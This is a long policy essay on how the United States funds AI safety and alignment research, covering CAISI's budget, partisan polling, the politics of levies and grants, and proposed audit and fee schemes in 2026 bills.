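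Alignment research benefits everyone, so in that respect it is closer to Social Security. But a pensioner gets a cheque every month, whereas a taxpayer who funds alignment research may never know whether it prevented anything. Hetherington's argument is about who benefits, not when, so applying it to distant benefits is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because taxpayers have to rely on trust both when the benefits go to other people and when they are distant.

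This can be true even though Aghion and colleagues found that distrustful people want more government control, because rules cost taxpayers much less than spending programmes do. Distrust of government therefore hurts support for grants more than support for an evaluator that voters see as part of the rules.

But distrust of companies doesn't always bring distrust of government with it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The White House changed parties during that period. Doubts that depend so much on who is president could ease among Democrats after the next election, whatever people think of the companies by then.

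### If AI becomes a party issue

The same figures also suggest a danger that Americans will come to see AI safety as one party's cause. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress, but spending bills will still need President Trump's signature and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Money for AI safety therefore needs Republican support.

For a while the parties felt much the same about AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Other surveys now find a gap. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures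 don't show how fast the gap has grown.

Attitudes to the companies show a clearer trend. In the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. By 2026 Democrats had a very low opinion of them, while Republicans' opinion had improved (The Washington Times, 2026). Opposition to data centres has also grown faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

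Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats are turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential campaign. If they succeed, a Republican who votes for an AI safety budget may appear to be helping them.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling it. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats with it in a September poll. Voters in both parties still agree about many of the remedies. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters in each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of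 Political Party* (2026). The institute favours regulation, so its questions may encourage agreement, but that wouldn't easily explain why the two parties' answers are so similar.

In the Politico poll that Goddard describes, Americans were split over whether to reduce the danger from AI if that meant slower progress and possibly losing the lead to other countries. Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Alignment research and testing don't require anyone to slow down, so a Republican politician who takes the risk seriously but worries about China can support both. An appeal based on dislike of AI companies is weaker with that politician, whose voters have come to like the companies more.

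## The case that public feeling hardly affects these budgets

Public hostility to AI companies can only help or hurt a safety budget if it influences the people who write the budget, and perhaps it mostly doesn't. On this view, officials, a few committee members and some organised groups decide small budget lines, and they care about national security, rivalry with China and the prestige of American science. Most voters never hear about these decisions, so their feelings about OpenAI make little difference.

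### Quiet and noisy politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) is the best academic support for this view. It studies who makes the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care a great deal about these rules and few voters follow them. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. He concludes more generally in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention voters pay to an issue, not what they think of it.

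Voters can only punish politicians for things they notice, and they don't notice much. On issues voters don't notice, a legislator gains little by learning a technical subject well enough to overrule the people who work in it, and so tends to defer to them. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. He thinks managers get their influence from this deference and from their skill at lobbying, not from campaign donations. Politics becomes noisy when the press covers an issue and many voters keep following it. Deferring to business then becomes risky for politicians, and business often loses. For example, Swiss business groups united against popular initiatives on executive pay and lost. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark A. Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and similarly found that the Chamber tended to lose unless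 the public agreed with it.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, concluded that quiet deals had continued despite years of anti-elite politics. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while it kept making deals with German car companies.

Culpepper's theory is mainly about business getting the policies it wants, and AI companies aren't fighting CAISI's budget. But other organised groups can also benefit when voters aren't watching, as Danish trade unions do, according to research Culpepper cites. Applied to CAISI, the theory suggests that its budget depends on the groups that write to the appropriations committees.

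### Is a $10 million budget line quiet?

CAISI's $10 million is about 0.5% of what Congress gave NIST for 2026, or about three cents per American, and few voters will have heard of it.

AI itself was not a major voting issue for most of 2026 either. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts what Congress's top priority should be, and 1% chose AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI didn't reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list. People can hold a firm opinion about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation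 as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

Politicians' beliefs about voters matter even more, because politicians respond to the attention they think they are getting. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April. Only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% included the cost of living.

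A small budget line can still attract public attention. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, argue that salience comes from what people do rather than being built into a policy area. If someone used a model in an attack after CAISI had tested it, CAISI's budget could be in the news within a day.

### Spending when rules are blocked

Some advocates have treated low public attention as a reason to concentrate on funding. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, made this case in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox 2025), published on the website Tech Policy Press on 18 March 2025. He cited a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe AI development to racing to be first, but argued that they didn't care enough to put AI safety on the political agenda. Rules on AI companies were therefore stuck, because they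 had too little public support to pass openly and were too politically risky to pass quietly.

Fox argues that money for alignment research avoids this problem. Both parties want to prevent cyberattacks on power grids and engineered pandemics, so the proposal "doesn't depend on a lot of public support". It would also be cheap. He estimates the whole world, companies included, was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment. He proposes a Global Alignment Fund backed by the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes. If each added 1% of its government's research spending, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. He thinks governments would learn something important even if such a large effort failed.

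But the fund may be too big for quiet politics. The United States has about half of the 11 countries' combined GDP, so its share would probably be well over $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times CAISI's budget. Congress would be unlikely to approve that much without public attention. Fox also suggests tax credits for AI companies that invest in alignment research, which politicians campaigning against those companies could easily attack.

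Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives similar advice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an essay for Transformer. She wrote it some time after the Paris AI summit of early 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. She recommends three things at once: persuading more people that AI safety matters, preparing policies for a time when interest rises, and meanwhile offering policies that also serve goals governments already have. For example, a government that cares mainly about growth can use its evaluators to spot technological trends, and one that cares about security can use them to understand foreign threats. She warns that the policies must genuinely serve those other goals.

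One drawback of this approach, which neither essay discusses, is that a budget Congress approves on security grounds will probably go mostly to security work. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models, which Senator Budd praised, are useful, but they don't show how to make either kind reliably do what people intend. Research on whether models deceive their users can also be presented as security research, though less easily than tests of whether models will help with bioweapons.

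### The letter to the House appropriators

For example, advocates asked for this money in a letter that ARI (2026) organised on 21 April. They sent it to four people: the chairs and senior Democrats of the House Appropriations Committee and of the subcommittee that handles NIST. They asked them to maintain, and preferably increase, the $55 million for NIST's AI work, including CAISI's $10 million, but gave no target figure for an increase.

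The 26 signatories included Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, and AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the personnel software company Workday also signed, as did two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Alliance for Digital Innovation. None of the largest AI developers signed.

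The first reason the signatories give is "maintaining the United States' edge" in AI. They say the money would help NIST and CAISI support American competitiveness through the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and they praise NIST's century of impartial work on standards and its "world-renowned expertise in measurement science". They mention risks from AI and protecting the public from harm, but in the same sentence they say that testing can build public trust and so "foster continued innovation". They don't criticise any company, and they treat distrust as something that better testing could reduce, to the industry's benefit. If hostility to the companies were the selling point, the signatories would have offered distrust as the reason for an outside check.

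The letter is good evidence of what these groups think will persuade appropriators, but weaker evidence of what does. Republicans controlled the House and the president had an AI plan, so any competent lobbyist would have mentioned competitiveness. Attacking AI companies would also have made it hard to get software trade associations to sign.

The breadth of the list may also help explain the small budget. Workday and Carnegie Mellon both want a well-funded NIST, but each asks Congress for many other things, and CAISI is unlikely to be a top priority for either. In quiet politics the groups that care most tend to win, but the groups that care most about CAISI are small safety organisations, which have much less to offer a committee member than a university or trade association does.

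### When AI became noisy

By September 2026 it was much harder to call AI a quiet issue. Leaders of the AI companies had issued a series of grim warnings, and OpenAI was urging congressional offices to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", while his former adviser Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke in favour of restricting AI at the same event in Washington. In an AP-NORC poll the next month, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 35% can't be compared with the 1% in May, because people could now name several issues.

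According to Culpepper's theory, politicians should then have stopped deferring to business and started responding to voters, and many tried to. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the House was due to leave in mid-September until after the election, and that 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes them: "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act".

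Congress stalled anyway, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing "our edge to China". Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, didn't expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, even though it was in the news every day. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

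Johnson's argument against a moratorium was much the same as ARI's first argument for funding NIST, that America should keep its edge. This supports the view that public feeling matters little, because worry about China shaped both debates, while voters' worries about the companies produced no law. Testing doesn't slow anyone down, so Johnson could support funding it without changing his mind about a moratorium.

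But September was a poor test of whether public feeling affects budgets. The dispute was about rules, which the president opposed, and an election was only a few weeks away. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait until January, when they expected to control at least one chamber. Passing a law is hard whether or not voters care, and Congress had also failed to pass AI legislation when fewer people were paying attention. In late 2024 Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work on it, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

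Stopping a bill is easier than passing one, and public feeling seems to have more effect there. After the proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, legislators and lobbyists came to see overriding those laws as a losing issue with voters, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). If somebody tried to abolish CAISI, its defenders could use public anger to make the cut embarrassing. They would find it harder to use that anger to raise a budget from $10 million to $100 million.

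Public outcry can also change which agency does the testing. Representative Trahan argued in September that her bill would keep AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, instead of hiding it in the national security apparatus. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. If Congress chooses between them, the decision could matter more for CAISI than several years of small budget increases.

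### What would show that the view is wrong

Congress settled CAISI's $10 million budget by January 2026, before AI became prominent in the midterms, so it can't show what happens to similar funding when voters are focused on AI. The spending bills Congress writes in 2027 will be a better test.

A large funding increase in those bills wouldn't by itself refute the view, because the warnings and cyberattacks of 2026 also strengthened the security case. Separate votes on CAISI's budget would be more informative. If a member of the House forced a vote on doubling it, and Republicans from districts with angry disputes over data centres supported the increase while other Republicans opposed it, the split would be hard to explain by security or China, which concern every district equally. It would also count against the view if candidates began to advertise their votes on CAISI's budget, or if Congress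 raised funding for alignment research that has no obvious connection with weapons or China.

The view that public feeling hardly affects these budgets would look much stronger if AI remained a leading issue through two more rounds of spending bills and CAISI's budget still followed the administration's requests.

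## The case that AI companies should pay instead of taxpayers

People who want AI companies to pay for safety research object to CAISI's $10 million because it comes from taxpayers, not because of the amount.

### Who creates the risk

In environmental policy this view is called the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever creates a danger should pay to study and prevent it. If a chemical plant might leak into a river, its owner, not the people downstream, should pay to test the water. AI companies choose to build models that may be dangerous, and their investors keep the profit if all goes well. Taxpayers had no say in that choice. If the state pays to find out how dangerous the models are, it covers a business expense for some very rich companies.

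Economists also like the principle because a company that pays for the harm it may cause has a motive to cause less of it. But this works only if the charge rises with the danger. A charge on revenue doesn't, so a company that halved the danger of its models would owe just as much on the same revenue. Nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to base a charge on it. For now, the principle can settle who pays for safety research, but it can't do much to make companies more careful.

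A sharper version of the argument is that some grants subsidise the industry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots easier to sell, and future alignment research may do the same for AI agents. Suppose a university uses a $2 million grant to find a way to stop models from inventing facts. Every developer gets a better product, and a developer that had set aside $2 million for the same problem can now spend it on training a more powerful model, so the grant has paid for more powerful AI. The argument is much weaker against research on rare failures that customers seldom notice.

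The usual objection to having AI companies pay is that they won't fund findings that hurt them. A developer that pays for outside research can choose topics that are safer for the company, or stop the funding after an awkward result. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary funding for safety research, but it doesn't apply to a compulsory charge, because a company can be made to pay for research it has no part in choosing.

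An American charge on AI companies would miss foreign developers, even though Americans can use their models and the research would help make those models safer too. This is a gap in the principle that AI companies should pay, but taxpayers already cover foreign developers' share and could continue to.

### Gifts, fees, levies and taxes

"The companies should pay" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much control the companies keep.

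| | Who sets the sum | Who chooses the projects | What happens if the company objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary gift** | The company | The company, or a body it trusts with the money | It stops giving |
| **User fee** | The regulator, usually up to the cost of its work | The regulator, within its legal duties | It can dispute the amount, but it has to pay to stay in business |
| **Levy** | The legislature, or an agency acting under a law | A public body, within the purpose the law states | It has to pay, and can lobby to change the law |
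| **General tax on AI** | The legislature | The legislature, through the ordinary budget | It has to pay, and can lobby to change the law |

A company's gift can still fund useful work if a public body chooses the projects, as happens with company contributions to British alignment grants. But everyone involved knows that the company can stop giving at any time.

A levy can fund both a government evaluator and alignment research. A user fee (a charge a company pays to the body that reviews or supervises it) suits the evaluator, which does specific work for each company. It is harder to justify for alignment research, since a study of deception in AI models isn't a service to any one developer.

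A general tax on AI companies raises money without reserving it for safety research. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggested as a possibility would be a levy if the law reserved the proceeds for that research. If the proceeds went into the Treasury's general fund, alignment researchers would still have to win funding from the appropriations committees every year.

American lawmakers also have a procedural reason to prefer fees. A charge that raises more than the cost of regulating the companies starts to look like a tax. In the House, taxes go to a different committee from AI bills, and many Republicans have pledged to oppose any tax increase. The easiest charge to put in an AI bill is therefore one that pays for the regulator and leaves nothing for research.

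### An opt-in fee for neutral audits

The most detailed recent plan for using industry money without industry control appeared in September, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, object that safety claims about AI still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on outside testers that companies pick. Nobody would accept that for drugs or aircraft, they argue. They want a federal clearinghouse to stand between the developers and the auditors, with four parts to the plan:

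1. Congress creates the clearinghouse, and the government directly oversees the firms that audit AI.
2. Auditors have to earn accreditation by meeting minimum benchmarks and standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and make it easier for new firms to enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse, not the developer, assigns an auditor to each audit.

Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened an obvious alternative, which is to have an independent agency do the testing. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss commissioners. If a president can pressure an agency, they would rather Congress have it oversee private auditors than do the testing itself.

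The fourth part matters most. Suppose ten firms audit AI models and one of them is lenient. If developers choose their auditors, the lenient firm can win all the business, which gives the other nine a reason to become lenient too. If the clearinghouse assigns the audits without asking the developers, the lenient firm gets about a tenth of them and gains nothing from its leniency. This goes further than financial auditing, where public companies still hire their own auditors.

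But public companies can't opt out of financial audits. If the fee is opt-in, careful developers can join at little risk, and those with something to hide will stay away. The small number of developers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Suppose all five split the cost of a $20 million-a-year clearinghouse, paying $4 million each. If two leave after bad audits, the other three have to pay about $6.7 million each, or the clearinghouse has to run on $12 million. Its staff would know this when deciding how hard to press a developer that was thinking of leaving.

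An opt-in fee could work if companies lost more by staying out than by joining. Public hostility helps a little, because a company that voters distrust gains more from an audit it couldn't rig. A legal duty to be audited would help more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that has to pay for an audit anyway might as well buy a more credible one. Even so, the companies that most need a strict auditor would have the best reason to hire their own auditor instead. Congress could fix this by making the clearinghouse the only legal source of audits, but that would make the fee mandatory.

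The plan also pays only for audits. Auditors might develop better tests as they work, but research on how to make models behave well would need another source of money.

### How the bills would pay for their regulators

The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* came closest to making companies pay for CAISI, though many safety groups rejected it because it would have overridden state laws. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and lets CAISI's director charge fees to private auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The fees couldn't exceed the cost of CAISI's work. They would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation".

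That phrase would let CAISI receive part of its income without having to compete for it in Congress each year. The fees could also recover the cost of all of CAISI's duties under the draft, including research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, so in principle the companies could have paid for the whole centre. But the draft only says that the director "may" charge them, and the section that creates CAISI and its fees would expire three years after becoming law.

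A month and a half later, most of this was gone from Representative Obernolte's July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would hand supervision to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of keeping a register of them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary would also have to write rules, license auditors and review reports of safety incidents. None of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) authorises money for this work. Taxpayers would have to pay for it through ordinary spending bills, or much of it wouldn't get done.

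The companies would pay a good deal under the July bill, but to private auditors. Each large developer would have to hire an outside firm every year to check whether it follows its own published safety plan. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months. For the yearly check, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still picks the firm, an arrangement that Garcia and Siegel Singh want to end. The bill's sponsors evidently saw some danger in this too, because the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent these organisations are.

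Anthropic prefers a similar arrangement. It has offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger to it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

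By December, Congress had three serious proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the first two rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which would make it easy to charge a fee for each application. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, so it would need the largest public staff of the three.

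There has been little debate about who would pay that staff. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers, safety standards and liability rules but not their funding. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong government oversight but doesn't mention its cost. A testing law without a budget can be nearly worthless. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a plan in which CAISI would test every frontier model before release, but developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, companies benefit when CAISI can't afford to hire evaluators. The institute also notes that because there are so few labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market of private auditors.

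New York is a more promising place to introduce a fee. Under the state's overhauled RAISE Act, developers of frontier models will have to report serious safety incidents to the Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department already recovers its running costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, so charging AI developers in the same way would be ordinary practice there.

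### What a $100 million levy would cost

The $100 million a year in the June draft is a convenient target for working out a levy. The rate is

rate = $100 million ÷ combined yearly revenue of the companies that pay

The lowest-revenue case comes from the July bill, which defines a developer as "very large" if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Five companies that only just passed the revenue test would together earn about $25 billion in three years, or $8.3 billion a year, so the rate would be 1.2%. The leading developers earn far more, and their revenues change quickly, so the other rows below use round totals to show how the rate would fall as revenue rises.

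| Combined yearly revenue | Rate that raises $100 million | Rate needed if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|
| $8.3 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $400 billion | 0.025% | 0.05% |

If a company passed the whole 0.1% charge on to its customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more. Customers would then be paying instead of shareholders, but the sum is too small for this to matter much.

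A fall in revenue is a bigger problem. If revenue halved and Congress left the rate alone, the levy would raise only $50 million. The evaluator would have to lay people off just when struggling companies were probably cutting their own safety teams. Congress could slow the drop by charging the levy on average revenue over three years, the period the July bill uses to decide which companies count as large. The levy would then raise $83 million in the first year after revenue halved, $67 million in the second and $50 million in the third. Or Congress could fix the total at $100 million and divide it among the companies by their share of revenue, which would keep the evaluator's income steady unless some of them went bankrupt.

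The definition of revenue would cause more argument than the rate. The July bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. If a levy did the same, it would include Google's advertising income, and Google would pay many times as much as a company that sold only AI, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on AI development spending might be fairer, because that spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk. But the July bill's definition of it includes security and evaluation, so a levy using that definition would charge companies more for testing their models.

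Enforcement would also need to change. Under the July bill, a developer that doesn't pay its registration fee owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If five companies split $100 million equally, each would owe $20 million. Unless the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day also applied, a company could save money by refusing to pay.

### Is a levy easier to pass than a grant?

Congress has so far appropriated money for CAISI but has not passed any levy or fee on AI developers, even though Wilson's scheme suggests that public hostility to AI companies should help a levy more than a grant. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The comparison is skewed against levies, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year and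 can put off a new charge indefinitely. But that difference also makes a levy harder to pass, and public anger wasn't enough to overcome it in 2026.

The demands of the industry's critics are more revealing. On 16 September a group that included Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports told the leaders of the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that the leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again" and couldn't be trusted to set safety rules. The group asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits as the minimum it would expect. It didn't ask for a levy or say who should pay for the audits. Announcing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She threatens companies with penalties for breaking the rules but doesn't suggest that they pay for enforcement.

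These critics may see funding as a detail for later, or may not want to give opponents a tax to attack. Distrust of the companies in 2026 mostly led to demands for rules, and the one broad fee proposed got smaller between June and July. The $100 million authorisation disappeared at the same time, so the smaller fee doesn't show that fees are harder to pass than public spending. Together, the two changes suggest that rising anger wasn't protecting either measure.

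The companies would probably object more to independent research than to the cost of a levy. Under Anthropic's draft, developers would pay for evaluations, and 0.1% of revenue is a small amount to pay for calmer politics. A public body with $100 million a year and the freedom to publish embarrassing results is a much bigger threat to them. A levy bill might therefore pass more easily if it gave the companies a say in how the money was used, but that would defeat most of the levy's purpose.

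Hostility toward AI companies may help a law that requires them to buy audits more than it helps a tax. Legislators can pass an audit law without voting for a tax, and the law makes companies pay for testing, as the polluter-pays principle requires. But it doesn't fund alignment research. If an auditor finds that a company can't tell whether its model is deceiving people, the auditor will report the problem, but someone else will have to solve it.

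The main danger in saying that companies should pay *instead of* taxpayers is that a member of Congress can vote against a grant by saying the companies ought to pay, and then never have to vote on a levy. The June draft avoided this problem for CAISI by authorising public money immediately and letting the centre charge the companies as well. Congress could fund alignment grants the same way, and cut the public share only once the levy was bringing in money.

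## Does distrust of AI companies make people want public spending?

People who expect AI to do harm are more likely to want it regulated, and large majorities would tax AI companies to help workers who lose their jobs. It is much less clear whether distrust of the companies makes people want the government to spend money on AI safety, because pollsters have almost never asked. On the closest question they have asked, fewer than half of Americans favoured federal funding for AI research in general.

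A poll about "AI" can also reflect people's feelings about the technology, the companies, the people who run them, data centres, and the government that would spend the money. Someone can use a chatbot every day but dislike the company that makes it, know nothing about its chief executive, oppose a data centre near home, and expect the government to waste whatever it spends.

### The technology itself

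The best evidence on how Americans feel about AI comes from surveys that recruit people at random. Roser (2026) gathered five such surveys for Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited about AI, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in the middle |
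| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% gave the positive answer; a middle answer was on offer |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% expected a negative impact on the United States over ten years, 18% a positive one |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good |

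Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that a fifth of young American adults believed the Holocaust never happened, but only 3% said so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Many of the polls on AI policy are opt-in, so their exact figures are less reliable than those in the table.

The size of the positive minority depends a good deal on whether people can choose a middle answer, but the negative side is larger every time and has grown. When Pew first asked in 2021, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one.

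One recent poll, however, found that views of AI had improved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Some of this may be a recovery from September, when the companies' own leaders gave grim warnings. Among Republicans, favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, fell one point behind in September and were 15 points ahead in October. Asking whether people view AI favourably also differs from asking whether they are more concerned than excited, because people can like a tool and still worry about where it leads. In the March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to look into something they were curious about.

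In Britain, opinion of AI has moved from undecided toward negative. The Office for National Statistics (2026) asked adults whether AI would benefit them. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who agreed barely changed, from 38% to 36%. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to its highest level so far.

### The companies and their leaders

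Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* comes closest to comparing distrust of the industry with distrust of the government. In June 2026, 52% of registered voters said Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. This large shift should make public oversight easier to defend, but nearly half of voters still consider big government the greater threat, and "Big Tech" covers much more than AI.

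People are especially suspicious of the companies' motives. In a June poll about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third weren't sure (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, but that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. In June, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Britons had an unfavourable view of tobacco and 4% a favourable one. Governments may therefore find it harder to do to AI companies what they did to tobacco companies.

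Most Americans have no opinion of the people who run OpenAI and Anthropic. Navigator found that 65% weren't familiar with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 83% weren't familiar with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both were unpopular among those who did know them. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are much better known, with unfavourable ratings of 56% and 53%. This matters because a levy needs a villain in Wilson's scheme, and the ones voters can name are known for social media and cars as well as AI.

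In November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are in general (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Asking about leaders as a group avoids the problem of names, but respondents may well have been thinking of Musk, so their answers are a poor guide to feelings about Altman or Amodei.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is growing much faster than worry about AI. The summer edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys taken about four months apart. The share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to data centres rose by about as much among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys,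 so a different mix of respondents can't explain the increase.

Heavy users of AI object to data centres too. Only 29% of people who used AI many times a month or more expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it. Yet 60% of the heavy users opposed a local data centre, nearly as many as the 64% of non-users. So votes against data centres are weak evidence of what people think of AI models, and probably even weaker evidence of whether they would pay someone to test those models.

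### The government that would spend the money

Distrust of AI companies would increase support for public spending most if people trusted the government to do better. But two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a survey of 2,064 adults in May.

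When people have to choose between the government and AI companies, they lean towards the government. Verasight found that 49% of respondents would give the government the final say in a dispute over AI safety, while 16% would give it to the company. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the case.

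Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes an earlier Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. (People could choose more than one.) Distrust of the companies therefore seems to create more demand for independent checks than for government ones. Grants to university researchers fit that demand well. CAISI might fit it too, since its staff are scientists who don't sell AI, but Gallup left respondents to decide who counts as independent.

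### Distrust and the demand for rules

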